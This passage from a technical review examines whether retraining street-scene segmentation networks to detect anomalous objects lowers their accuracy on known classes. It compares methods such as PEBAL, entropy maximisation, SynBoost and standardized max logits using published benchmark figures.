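Zhu and colleagues split the labelled images into training and validation cities in three ways. The standard split, cv0, holds out Frankfurt, Lindau and Münster. Another, cv2, holds out Mönchengladbach, Strasbourg and Stuttgart and puts all the other cities into training, including the three standard validation cities. Networks trained on cv2 did better on the test images, so Zhu and colleagues used cv2 for their final submission. This is legitimate for a test score, but the standard validation score then doesn't measure accuracy on new images, because the networks were trained on the standard validation cities.

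Two other sources connect cv2 to the published weights. NVIDIA's instructions for the released code use cv2 for the WideResNet38 network and list separate weights for cv0. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), who introduced PEBAL in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, state that the network with 90.3% on validation used the cv2 split. A cv0 version they tested from the same source scored 81.8%.

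Not all of the 8.5-point gap comes from training on the validation images. The cv0 version was also trained without two improvements: extra labelled frames generated from video, and a relaxed loss that accepts either neighbouring class at the border between two objects. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with a smaller encoder, the two together raised mIoU from 79.5% to 81.4%. If they help the larger network about as much, more than six points of the gap remain, and training on the validation images is the obvious explanation.

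This could make the measured loss either too high or too low. On training images, a network tends to score the best class well above the next, so fine-tuning may shift the logits without changing many labels. The same shift would change the labels of borderline pixels on an unfamiliar street. In that case, the measured loss of about one point is too low. Larger losses on unfamiliar images would fit the earlier results on WildDash and the difficult Fishyscapes images.

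Chan and colleagues fine-tuned on the standard 2,975 training images, which do not include the validation cities. The network may have lost some of what it had learned from those cities, which would lower its validation score even without any outliers. It can't have lost much, because 89% is still far above the 81.8% of the cv0 version.

Chan and colleagues also changed the training recipe for fine-tuning, using the ordinary segmentation loss, only the hand-labelled images, and crops of 480 pixels instead of 800. This removed the two improvements that had added almost two points with the smaller encoder, which alone could explain a drop of 1.3 points. Four epochs of the same fine-tuning without COCO images would separate this effect from that of the outliers, but they report no such control.

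The one-point loss is therefore weak evidence about accuracy on new streets. The Cityscapes test images avoid this problem, and the developers of residual pattern learning, a later detector, used them to compare Meta-OoD with PEBAL.

### The larger loss in the weaker network

DualGCN lost about four points of mIoU and gained 15 points of AP on Lost & Found, half the gain of DeepLabv3+. The two networks did not receive the same treatment, so the experiment can't show that weaker networks have less spare capacity and therefore lose more segmentation accuracy when retrained to detect anomalies.

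Chan and colleagues fine-tuned DualGCN for 11 epochs, compared with four for DeepLabv3+, but used a learning rate ten times lower and gave the outliers a smaller weight (λ = 0.25 instead of 0.9). They chose the settings that gave the best results. The longer training might explain the larger loss, but the other two changes should have made the training gentler. If the batch sizes were equal, the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate was only about a quarter of that for DeepLabv3+. The settings therefore don't easily explain the larger loss, but they can't be ruled out because their effects may interact.

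The checkpoint could also explain the difference. DualGCN's baseline of 80% is an ordinary validation score for a network of that period, with no sign that the network was trained on the validation images. Its drop in accuracy may therefore be closer to the true effect of entropy maximisation on new streets, and the DeepLabv3+ figure may be too low. The two networks also differ in architecture and original training, and DualGCN has only one published run. Because the scores are rounded, its drop from 80% to 76% could be anywhere from three to five points.

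The DualGCN result shows that entropy maximisation can be followed by a drop of several points in closed-set accuracy, even at a low learning rate. Testing whether the strength of the network matters would require training strong and weak versions of one architecture on the standard split, then fine-tuning them all with the same range of settings.

### PEBAL and its abstention penalty

PEBAL, short for pixel-wise energy-biased abstention learning, lets the network decline to choose a known class. Tian and colleagues add a twentieth output for this, the abstention class. They also replace entropy with the free energy, which they compute from the logits z of the known classes:

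E = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

Strong evidence for any known class makes E very negative, and weak evidence for all of them makes it higher. The logits 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example give E = −4.2, and subtracting 5 from each raises E to 0.8. The free energy therefore reflects the overall level of evidence, as the highest logit does.

For a pixel of a known class, the abstention loss, written with probabilities, is

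−log( p(correct class) + p(abstain) / a )

The loss gives the network partial credit for abstaining, and the penalty a determines how much. Earlier abstention methods used one fixed penalty for all inputs. PEBAL instead calculates the penalty for each pixel as a = E², so it changes as the network learns.

Suppose the network gives a road pixel 50% for road and 40% for abstention. If E is −12, the penalty is 144 and the 40% adds only 0.3 percentage points to the 50%, so the network can lower its loss a great deal by moving probability from abstention to road. If E is −2, the penalty is 4 and the 40% adds 10 points, so the same move lowers the loss less. The network therefore has less reason to avoid abstaining where the evidence for the known classes is weak.

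A second group of loss terms trains the energy directly. Known pixels incur a loss if their energy is above −12, and outlier pixels if theirs is below −6, which pushes the energies of the two groups apart. Two small regularisation terms penalise energy differences between neighbouring pixels and extreme energies across the image, on the assumption that anomalies form connected regions and are rare.

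PEBAL also presents the outliers differently, by pasting objects cut from COCO images into Cityscapes scenes. Tian and colleagues argue that the whole COCO images used in Meta-OoD contain only anomalous pixels, which makes training unstable and removes the street context that the known classes need. To protect segmentation further, they fine-tune only the final classification block for 20 epochs. This updates 1.3 million weights, compared with 137.1 million in Meta-OoD. At test time, the anomaly score is the smoothed free energy, and the labels come from the 19 original outputs, so a high abstention output does not replace a label.

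Tian and colleagues tested PEBAL on two DeepLabv3+ networks and reported a loss of 0.2 to 0.7 points of Cityscapes mIoU. One was the WideResNet38 network that had been trained on the validation images. The other, which had a ResNet101 encoder and an mIoU of 80.3%, was trained on the standard split. Its result is therefore better evidence that the loss on unseen images is small than anything in the Meta-OoD experiments.

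PEBAL greatly improved detection with both backbones. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, AP rose from 16.1% with plain free energy to 58.8% with PEBAL for WideResNet38, and from 25.8% to 59.8% for ResNet101. On the hidden test images, PEBAL's AP was 44.2%, just above SynBoost's 43.2%, and its FPR95 was 7.6%, about half of SynBoost's 15.8%. AP also rose from 14.3% to 64.4% on the cv0 version of WideResNet38, so familiarity with the validation cities does not explain the improvement. However, Tian and colleagues report that version's mIoU only before fine-tuning, when it was 81.8%.

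The PEBAL experiments don't show which part of the method protects segmentation accuracy. They removed parts of the loss one at a time and measured detection, but not mIoU. On the original Lost & Found test set, abstention with a fixed penalty had an AP of 72.7%, the energy loss alone 70.2%, and the full method 78.3%. The drop in mIoU might be small because of the loss function, the pasted objects or leaving most of the network unchanged.

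PEBAL doesn't detect anomalies well on every dataset. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, which includes snow and night scenes, its AP is only 5.0%, compared with 85.1% for entropy maximisation and 15.7% even for the highest softmax probability. A small loss of segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes isn't worthwhile if the gain in detection disappears when the road looks different.

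### Later fine-tuning with before-and-after scores

*Anomaly-Aware Semantic Segmentation via Style-Aligned OoD Augmentation* (Zhang, Sakmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger drop in mIoU for PEBAL than PEBAL's developers do. The table gives the paper's mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images and AP on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, all for the WideResNet38 network whose training data included the validation cities.

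| Fine-tuning | mIoU | AP |
|---|---|---|
| None, free energy as score | 90.62 | 16.05 |
| Meta-OoD | 89.00 | 41.31 |
| PEBAL | 89.12 | 58.81 |
| One-versus-rest loss, free energy as score | 90.39 | 70.87 |

PEBAL loses 1.5 points here, more than twice the maximum loss Tian and colleagues report. Their baseline is 90.3% instead of 90.62%, so the evaluations may differ in some detail, but the loss would still be 1.2 points from the lower baseline. It is unclear from the published figures which estimate is right.

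The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method. It treats each logit as the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "is this road?", and pushes down the five highest logits on outlier pixels. A generative model also makes the pasted COCO objects look like Cityscapes, so that the network cannot recognise them by their photographic style alone. Like PEBAL, the method fine-tunes only the last part of the network, but its mIoU falls by just 0.2 points. On the ResNet101 network, which was not trained on the validation images, mIoU stayed at 80.50%, while AP with free energy rose from 25.8% to 69.9%. An exact tie is a little surprising after 20 epochs of changes to the final layer, but it suggests that any loss was very small.

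Entropy maximisation still works on newer networks. Shoeb and colleagues used a network with the DINOv2 encoder in their LostAndFound-NoKnown comparison, where entropy maximisation lowered FPR95 from 14.9% to 1.2%. They list a single mIoU for the whole comparison, so their results do not show how the retraining affected segmentation.

*Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (2026) trains a segmentation network with an additional anomaly decoder and several extra loss terms for 500 epochs, instead of briefly fine-tuning it. In a comparison on Cityscapes, the paper finds that these additions act as regularisation and improve closed-set accuracy. Chan and colleagues had suggested a similar effect when the entropy of known pixels fell after outlier training, although their mIoU fell too. Long joint training can let the known classes shape the shared layers throughout, which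 a few epochs of fine-tuning do not allow. The result therefore doesn't show that a finished network can be retrained with outliers without losing closed-set accuracy.

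## Why retraining can lower accuracy on known classes

Published drops in mIoU after retraining range from a few tenths of a point to almost ten points. One possible cause is the training loss, which might reward wrong labels on known classes. To check this, one can work out the output that minimises each loss and see whether it still labels known pixels correctly.

### The ideal output under each loss

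Take all the training pixels that share a certain appearance, surroundings included. Some may belong to known classes and others to outliers. Let a be the known share, weighted as in the loss, and let b = 1 − a be the outlier share. Among the known pixels, let q_c be the fraction that belongs to class c. Entropy maximisation uses even probabilities over the K known classes as the target for outliers, so the average loss on these pixels is

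−Σ_c (a · q_c + b/K) · log p(class c)

A sum of this form is smallest when each probability equals the number that multiplies its logarithm. The ideal output is therefore

p(class c) = a · q_c + b/K

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved this for image classifiers, and the same argument applies to pixels. Outliers add the same amount, b/K, to every class's probability, so the class that would be most probable without outliers remains the most probable as long as a is above zero.

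With void as an extra class, the ideal probabilities are a · q_c for each known class c and b for void. Void is the most probable class wherever b is larger than a times the largest q_c.

Suppose 40% of the weight for a certain appearance comes from known pixels and 60% from outliers. Of the known pixels, 70% are fence and 30% are wall. With the 19 Cityscapes classes, the ideal outputs are:

| Output | No outliers | Even probabilities on outliers | Void as an extra class |
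|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Wall | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Each other known class | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Void | – | – | 0.60 |

Entropy maximisation still gives the label "fence", but the extra class changes it to "void". If a developer ignores the void output when choosing the label, the result is "fence" again. The label can be "void" even where most of the weight comes from known pixels. In this example, an outlier share of 42% is enough. This would help explain why the void classifier has a lower mIoU in Fishyscapes (70.4%) than entropy maximisation (79.0%).

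Bitterwolf and colleagues also analysed training on the free energy and proved that the ideal network keeps the class probabilities of an ordinary classifier. This is possible because a network can encode the anomaly score in the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. PEBAL adds an abstention loss to its energy loss, so the proof covers only part of its training loss.

A perfect network would therefore lose no closed-set accuracy through entropy maximisation or energy training. Any accuracy lost in practice must come from limited capacity, incomplete optimisation or the data. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that their results describe a limit, which training may approach arbitrarily slowly.

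The formula also shows that pixels resembling outliers are most at risk. Fence leads wall by 0.40 without outliers but by only 0.16 with them. If the outlier share were 90%, the lead would shrink to 0.04, and an error of a few hundredths in the network's probabilities could change the label. Pixels that look nothing like any outlier have a b close to zero, so their ideal output hardly changes.

### Conflicting gradients in shared layers

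Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection*, blame part of the loss on contradictory gradients. On a known pixel, the ordinary segmentation loss raises the logit of the correct class and lowers all the others. On an outlier pixel, entropy maximisation changes each logit according to

p(class c) − 1/K

With 19 classes, a training step lowers the logits of classes with a predicted probability above 5.3% and raises the logits of those below it. If a network gives a box on the road a 90% probability of being road and spreads the rest evenly over the other 18 classes, the step lowers the road logit and raises the other 18, including fence and train. Wu and colleagues object that this strengthens the evidence for classes that are not there. The energy loss does not have this effect on outliers, but on pixels of known classes it raises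 the logits of wrong classes along with the correct one.

Opposite changes on different pixels need not conflict, since the ideal network satisfies both parts of the loss. They do conflict when the pixels have similar features. *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (2026) derives a condition for a simple case in which training changes only the last layer. Let h be the features of a known pixel and p its class probabilities, and let h′ and p′ be those of an outlier. A small step that raises the outlier's energy changes the classification loss on the known pixel in proportion to

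(h · h′) × (p′(correct class) − Σ_c p(class c) · p′(class c))

A positive result means the step makes the known pixel's prediction worse. Suppose the network gives a fence pixel 60% for fence and 40% for wall, and gives an outlier with similar features 90% for fence and 10% for wall. The second factor is then 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32, so the step weakens the evidence for fence. If the outlier had 90% for wall instead, the factor would be −0.32 and the step would help. The step would have no effect if the features were unrelated or if the network already gave the known pixel 100% for fence.

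Retraining should therefore reduce accuracy mainly on pixels of known classes where the network's predictions are uncertain. That would fit the larger drops in accuracy on WildDash and on the difficult Fishyscapes images, but the formula doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in a real segmentation network.

In a full network, training also changes the features. Wu and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional simulation with two classes. Training the network to give outliers equal probabilities for both classes moves their features towards the space between the classes, and outliers that start far away may end up among the known examples. The last layer must then produce opposite outputs for similar features.

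Shared layers can also help. Bevandić and colleagues let their outlier head share layers with the class outputs partly in the hope of "synergy between tasks", and their matched comparisons include both gains and losses. Wu and colleagues designed an outlier loss that pushes outliers away from the nearest class instead of towards the middle, and replaced the last layer with one that models each class as a Gaussian cluster. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, rose from 95.11% to 96.38%. The gain may have come from the new layer rather than the outliers, but the result shows that a network trained on outliers can be more accurate than an ordinary one.

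### Drift, ambiguous outliers and rare classes

Fine-tuning may also damage features that took a long time to learn. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a separate uncertainty function on a frozen segmentation network before fine-tuning the features. This detected anomalies better than training both at once, and they suspect that a poorly calibrated anomaly score disrupts the features early in training. Because the comparison measured detection, it is only indirect evidence about the known classes. PEBAL loses little accuracy on the known classes, which also fits this explanation because it leaves most of the network unchanged. However, a low learning rate does not always prevent larger losses, since DualGCN lost four points despite using one.

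The outlier images may contain known classes. Chan and colleagues filtered their COCO images to avoid this, but a photograph of a giraffe usually contains trees and sky, which are also Cityscapes classes. If the whole photograph counts as an outlier, every tree in it raises the outlier share b for pixels that look like trees. Under entropy maximisation, vegetation would still have the highest probability in the ideal output, but by a smaller margin. With an extra void class, some tree pixels could be classified as void.

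Void pixels carry a greater risk of this kind. Street lights and the backs of traffic signs are void in Cityscapes, but they look much like the known classes pole and traffic sign. Bevandić and colleagues' outlier head limits the damage because such mix-ups can affect the class outputs only through the shared layers.

Bayesian DeepLab trains on no outliers, so its lower accuracy needs a different explanation. Its random layers leave less capacity for each prediction, and averaging several passes may not make up for this. Its shallower encoder may also contribute.

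Any of these mechanisms could reduce accuracy most on rare classes. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022) argue in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* that retraining shifts the boundaries between known classes, so that a network may label fence or sidewalk pixels as road. This is plausible for fences, which cover 0.85% of the Cityscapes training pixels. Chan and colleagues gave the known classes a tenth of the total weight in the loss, so fence pixels had less than a thousandth of the weight in training but one nineteenth in mIoU. A training step could misclassify many fence pixels, raise entropy on outliers slightly, and still lower the total loss.

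### Accuracy under changed conditions

The calculation of the ideal output applies only to images like those in the training set. It doesn't cover a noisy camera or a foggy street, and the Cityscapes validation images don't test these conditions either. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) compares image classifiers on clean photographs and on the same photographs with added random noise. The last column gives the share of outlier images that the detector accepts as known when it accepts 95% of known images (all figures in percent).

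| Known classes | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outliers | 96.1 | 87.4 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Even probabilities on outliers | 96.0 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | 96.1 | 79.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Decoupled uncertainty | 96.0 | 88.0 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | No outliers | 85.2 | 74.8 | 58.2 |
| ImageNet-200 | Even probabilities on outliers | 84.9 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
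| ImageNet-200 | Decoupled uncertainty | 85.7 | 75.6 | 49.1 |

Outlier training barely lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, as the calculation predicts. On noisy images, training for uniform probabilities lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, a drop that a developer who tested only clean images would miss. On ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes and larger images, the same training barely lowered accuracy, but it didn't improve detection much either.

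Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the outlier loss to test the trade-off, a test missing from the Fishyscapes table. With a weight of zero, the error on noisy CIFAR-10 images was 9.6% and the classifier missed 35.2% of outliers. With a weight of 0.0005, the error rose to 13.6% and the share of missed outliers fell to 8.4%. With a weight of 0.5, a thousand times larger, the error rose to 18.5% but the share of missed outliers fell only to 5.6%. Most of the gain in detection came with the first four percentage points of lost accuracy. These errors are lower than those implied by the main results above, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

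They explain the loss with a theorem about training for even probabilities:

loss on changed images ≥ C − √2 · E[√(outlier loss − log K)] − 2d

Here C is a constant, E is the average over outliers, and d measures how differently networks of a given type can behave on changed images and on outliers. As the outlier loss falls towards its minimum of log K, the lower bound on the left-hand side rises.

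The theorem limits the classification loss, −log p(correct class), not accuracy. In the fence example, the probability of fence falls from 0.70 to 0.31, which raises the loss from 0.36 to 1.17, but the label is still correct. If d is large, the limit also falls below zero and adds no information, because the loss can't be negative anyway. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that d stays limited because some outliers closely resemble known objects. By the constants in their proof, with 19 classes and unambiguous labels, d would have to be below about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the limit to be above zero. With a flexible network that can easily tell foggy cars from sofas, d may well be higher than that.

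Their own method, decoupled uncertainty learning, avoids the loss of accuracy. Like Dirichlet DeepLab, it outputs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Training spreads this distribution out on outliers but keeps its average close to what it was before fine-tuning. For two classes, α values of 7 and 3 give the same average probabilities as 70 and 30, but a more spread-out distribution. The anomaly score can therefore change without changing the label. In theory, energy training can do the same by changing the logits' overall level, but in practice it still lost more than eight points on noisy images.

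Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that outlier exposure cut accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10%. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds for each. The shifted images were photographs of the same classes from two other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and fog. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell.

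Li and colleagues conclude that developers must deliberately choose between recognising known classes under changed conditions and detecting the change. Decoupled uncertainty learning is a counterexample, at least for noise.

These drops in accuracy may not be the same size in street scenes. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 by 32 pixels and one label, so a little noise can hide much of the evidence, whereas a segmentation network can also use the surrounding street. Li and colleagues trained from scratch with two outlier images for every known one, while Chan and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network with one outlier image for every ten known ones. However, Chan and colleagues gave the outlier loss nine times the weight of the ordinary loss, while Li and colleagues gave it half the weight.

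Gao and colleagues provide a more direct test. ACDC-POC consists of 200 street photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with anomalies added by an image generator. MUAD is a simulated dataset, from which they used 240 difficult images. Neither overlaps with Cityscapes, so a network that has trained on the Cityscapes validation images has no unfair advantage. These are their results for DeepLabv3+, in percent:

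| Training | ACDC-POC mIoU | ACDC-POC AP | MUAD mIoU | MUAD AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.9 | 3.9 | 29.5 | 1.3 |
| PEBAL | 45.6 | 20.7 | 29.1 | 7.8 |
| Altered images | 48.6 | 2.1 | 29.4 | 1.0 |
| Altered images and outliers | 46.8 | 80.7 | 27.8 | 21.0 |
| Generated images with outliers | 54.1 | 82.4 | 31.3 | 36.1 |

PEBAL lost 1.3 points on ACDC-POC and 0.4 on MUAD. Its developers reported drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points on Cityscapes, so bad weather and darkness may have increased the drop, but it stayed far below ten points. "Altered images" means training with changes such as blur and shifted colours. Adding outliers to this training lowered mIoU by 1.8 and 1.6 points on the two datasets. Altering the images without adding outliers lowered AP on both, so training for changed conditions can also harm anomaly detection.

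The last row is Gao and colleagues' own method, which uses an image generator to redraw Cityscapes scenes with different weather, lighting and locations and to add unfamiliar objects. With this method, the network gained 7.2 points of mIoU on ACDC-POC. Most of the gain probably comes from training on the known classes in more varied conditions. The outliers may still have reduced accuracy, but better training data can more than make up for any loss they cause.

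Per-class scores also show that retraining with outliers need not lower accuracy on rare classes. On ACDC-POC, IoU rose from 17.5% to 40.8% for wall, from 19.4% to 32.2% for rider and from 37.7% to 58.2% for sidewalk. It fell by 1.8 points for fence, but it fell further, by 2.9 points, for vegetation, a common class. Gao and colleagues suspect that the generator draws some classes poorly.

Lower accuracy under changed conditions may not always matter. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a detector should reject altered images that lie outside the conditions in which a network can work reliably. If fog hides the edge of the road, a warning is more useful than a guess at where it is. But if a pedestrian appears in light rain, the car still needs the correct label. The paper concedes that no universal boundary separates the two cases. A single mIoU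 for a set of bad-weather images counts errors in both alike.

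## SynBoost and other detectors added to a finished network

In the first Fishyscapes results, no detector on the unchanged network exceeded an AP of 4.7% on the real obstacles of Lost & Found. In 2021 and 2022, three post-hoc detectors reached 31% to 62%.

### How SynBoost works

Di Biase and colleagues start from three ways a segmentation network can mislabel an unfamiliar object. It may give the whole object one wrong class, such as "person" for a bird. It may split the object into several classes, such as person, vegetation and terrain for a dog. Or it may miss the object and label a box on the street "road". Softmax entropy is high in the second case but low in the other two, where the network assigns the wrong label with high confidence.

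Image resynthesis, which Lis and colleagues introduced in 2019, can catch errors that the segmentation network makes with high confidence. A generative network produces a new street image from the label map alone. If the segmentation network has labelled a box "road", the new image shows bare road where the photograph shows a box, and a second network can learn to spot the difference. Resynthesis has trouble when the segmentation network gives an object a patchwork of labels, because the generator can't turn them into a coherent image to compare with the photograph. SynBoost therefore combines resynthesis with measures of uncertainty.

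The finished segmentation network first labels the photograph. For each pixel, SynBoost records the softmax entropy and a second measure, the softmax distance:

D = 1 − p(most probable class) + p(second most probable class)

A pixel with 84% for person and 11% for car gets a distance of 0.27, and a tie between two classes gives 1.

A generator trained on Cityscapes then turns the label map into a new image at half the original resolution. The label map doesn't record colours, so a red car may turn blue, and comparing raw pixel values would flag it. SynBoost avoids this by passing both images through VGG, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and adding up the differences between their features. This "perceptual difference" depends more on content than on colour, and SynBoost uses it as a third uncertainty map.

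Next, a dissimilarity network takes the photograph, the generated image, the label map and the three uncertainty maps, and outputs an anomaly score for each pixel. The final score is a weighted average of this output and the uncertainty maps. Di Biase and colleagues chose the weights by trying combinations. When they let the network learn the weights instead, AP on the Lost & Found validation images rose from 55.1% to 59.6%, but FPR95 rose from 39.6% to 58.6%.

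Only the dissimilarity network needs to be trained on anomalies. Some of its training examples follow Lis and colleagues, who changed the class of a random object in a correct label map and generated an image from the altered map. These examples cover only the case where an object is given a single wrong class, so Di Biase and colleagues added the void regions of Cityscapes, which they marked as anomalies and paired with the labels that the segmentation network predicts there. They acknowledge that this makes SynBoost dependent on outlier data.

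### Whether SynBoost refutes the trade-off

These are the results on the hidden Fishyscapes test images, in percent:

| Detector | Network retrained | mIoU | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 | Web AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Resynthesis++ | no | 83.5 | 5.70 | 48.05 | 29.60 | 27.13 | 12.46 |
| SynBoost | no | 83.5 | 43.22 | 15.79 | 72.59 | 18.75 | 61.31 |
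| Outlier head | yes | 77.3 | 30.92 | 22.18 | 84.02 | 10.34 | 63.99 |

Image Resynthesis++ is Di Biase and colleagues' version of the older method, using the same segmentation network and generator as SynBoost. Its low AP shows that a strong segmentation network alone does not explain SynBoost's success.

SynBoost's results on Lost & Found are enough to show that the best detection of real obstacles need not reduce segmentation accuracy. Its mIoU is also 6.2 points higher than the outlier head's, but this is not further evidence, because SynBoost uses the stronger segmentation network by Zhu and colleagues.

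SynBoost still relies on outliers, using void regions as examples in training. Di Biase and colleagues trained several reduced versions five times each and averaged the results on the Lost & Found validation images. AP was 55% for the complete system, 39% without the uncertainty maps, and 15% with neither the maps nor the void regions. The void regions therefore contributed a large part of the gain. SynBoost does show that outlier exposure can work without retraining the segmentation network.

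Retraining also gave better results on Static and Web, where the outlier head's AP was 11.4 and 2.7 points higher than SynBoost's. By mid-2021, a newer outlier head had reached an AP of 96.8% on Static with an mIoU of 79.6%, according to the leaderboard scores in *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Scores on Static may be inflated for the outlier head, because it trained on pasted patches, and also for SynBoost. The backgrounds in Static are Cityscapes validation images, and SynBoost's segmentation network had trained on those images if Di Biase and colleagues used the same published weights as Chan and colleagues.

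A direct test would attach a separate detector to one copy of a network, retrain another copy with the same outliers, and compare both scores. The leaderboard entries differ in too many other ways for such a test.

### Running time

A detector can be too slow to use in a car, and mIoU doesn't measure speed. SynBoost took 1,514 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time. The segmentation network alone took 1,256 milliseconds. The detector added about a fifth to that, with 192 milliseconds to generate the new image, 13 to compute the perceptual difference and 53 to run the dissimilarity network.

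Di Biase and colleagues also built a lighter version with a faster segmentation network, ICNet, and a faster generator. It takes 175 milliseconds, of which segmentation needs only 47. The detector now takes almost three times as long as the segmentation itself. These are the scores on the validation images, in percent:

| Version | mIoU | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 |
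|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 83.5 | 55.1 | 39.6 | 61.5 | 25.6 |
| Light | 70.6 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 |

Switching to the light version lowers mIoU by 12.9 points, more than any retrained network on the early Fishyscapes leaderboard lost. On a fixed time budget, a post-hoc detector can reduce closed-set accuracy even though it doesn't damage the segmentation network, because it uses time that a larger and more accurate network could have used. The outlier head needs little extra time because it shares most of its layers with the segmentation outputs.

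Di Biase and colleagues see the table as evidence that better segmentation and synthesis lead to better anomaly detection. This is plausible for a method that compares a photograph with an image generated from its labels. But they changed both networks at once, so the table can't show how much each one contributed.

### Standardized max logits

Jung and colleagues proposed a formula that needs neither training nor outliers. They noticed that the highest logit has a different typical range for each predicted class. An unknown object that the network labels "road" can have a higher logit than a real train, so a single threshold for all classes works poorly. Their remedy is to standardize the highest logit L within the predicted class c:

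S = (L − μ_c) / σ_c

Here μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the highest logit over all training pixels that the network assigns to class c. The anomaly score is −S.

Suppose pixels labelled road have an average highest logit of 15 and pixels labelled train an average of 8, both with a standard deviation of 2. A box labelled road with a logit of 10 has an S of −2.5, while a typical train pixel with a logit of 8 has an S of 0. The box therefore looks more anomalous than the train after standardization, although its raw logit is higher.

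Two further steps use each pixel's surroundings. Logits are often low along the border between two classes, which causes false alarms, so Jung and colleagues replace the scores there with averages from nearby pixels that are not on the border. They then smooth the whole map. On the Lost & Found validation images, standardization alone raised AP from 18.8% to 27.6% and lowered FPR95 from 38.1% to 15.5%. The two extra steps raised AP to 36.6% but barely changed FPR95. Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing might erase very small obstacles.

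On the hidden test images, the method had an AP of 31.1% and an FPR95 of 21.5% on Lost & Found, and an AP of 53.1% and an FPR95 of 19.6% on Static. Without any retraining, it did slightly better on Lost & Found than the outlier head in the table above, and the mIoU of its DeepLabv3+ network stayed at 80.3%. On an RTX 3090 card, it increased the time per image from 60.5 to 75.0 milliseconds, while SynthCP, another resynthesis method, took 146.9 milliseconds.

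The gain from standardization depends heavily on the network and the images. With three lighter encoders, AP on Lost & Found was only between 14% and 19%. On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs of unusual hazards, standardization raised AP by just 1.4 points over the raw logit. It seems to do harm on SegmentMeIfYouCan. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) reports an AP of 18.6% on the obstacle images, compared with 43.4% for plain softmax. The averages used for standardization come from Cityscapes and may not fit other roads.

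### Nearest neighbours in transformer features

The nearest-neighbour detector in the first Fishyscapes results had an AP of 3.5% on Lost & Found. Three years later, *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) reached 62.2% with much the same idea. Its method, cDNP, stores 100,000 feature vectors from the training images. For each patch of a new image, it computes the average distance to the three closest stored vectors. It then scales this distance and the network's free energy to similar ranges and adds them.

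The improvement comes mainly from the features, which Galesso and colleagues took from transformers. These networks divide an image into patches and exchange information between patches according to how well vectors called queries and keys match. On RoadAnomaly, the distances alone had an AP of 27.8% with features from ResNet50, a conventional encoder, and 79.5% with features from a small transformer. With a larger transformer, AP was 85.4% when the keys were used as features and 71.6% when the ordinary output of the same layer was used.

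The three post-hoc detectors compare as follows on the Lost & Found test images, in percent:

| Detector | Added to the network | Outlier data | mIoU | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost | Generator and dissimilarity network | Void regions | 83.5 | 43.2 | 15.8 |
| Standardized max logits | Formula | None | 80.3 | 31.1 | 21.5 |
| cDNP | Stored feature vectors | None | – | 62.2 | 8.9 |

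cDNP has no mIoU in the table because Galesso and colleagues list this score only for related networks. Those range from 72% to 81%, and they reveal a less obvious way to lose accuracy. The network with the best segmentation, a modern convolutional one, had an mIoU of 81% but a cDNP score of only 47% AP on RoadAnomaly. A small transformer had 72% and 80%. A developer who chose between these two for the sake of anomaly detection would give up nine points of mIoU before adding any detector. A much larger transformer avoided the dilemma, with 80% and 86%.

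Galesso and colleagues observed that anomaly detection tends to peak before the segmentation loss has fully converged, then declines as the network becomes overconfident. They kept the weights with the best segmentation. Stopping earlier might have improved detection but lowered mIoU, so a trade-off can arise even in a network that never trains on outliers.

They also tested cDNP on a version of the network trained with outlier exposure. AP on Lost & Found rose from 62.2% to 69.8%, and FPR95 fell from 8.9% to 7.5%. This is a closer comparison than most on the leaderboard because the detector and the type of network stay the same. They give no mIoU for either version, so the effect of outlier exposure on closed-set accuracy is unknown.

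cDNP is weaker on very small objects because its features are coarse. A photograph of 1280 by 720 pixels yields only 45 rows of 80 patches, each about 16 pixels wide. On the obstacle images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, its AP was 72.7%, compared with 85.1% for entropy maximisation. The search is also expensive, since 3,600 patches and 100,000 stored vectors require 360 million distances per image.

### Post-hoc detectors in 2025 and 2026

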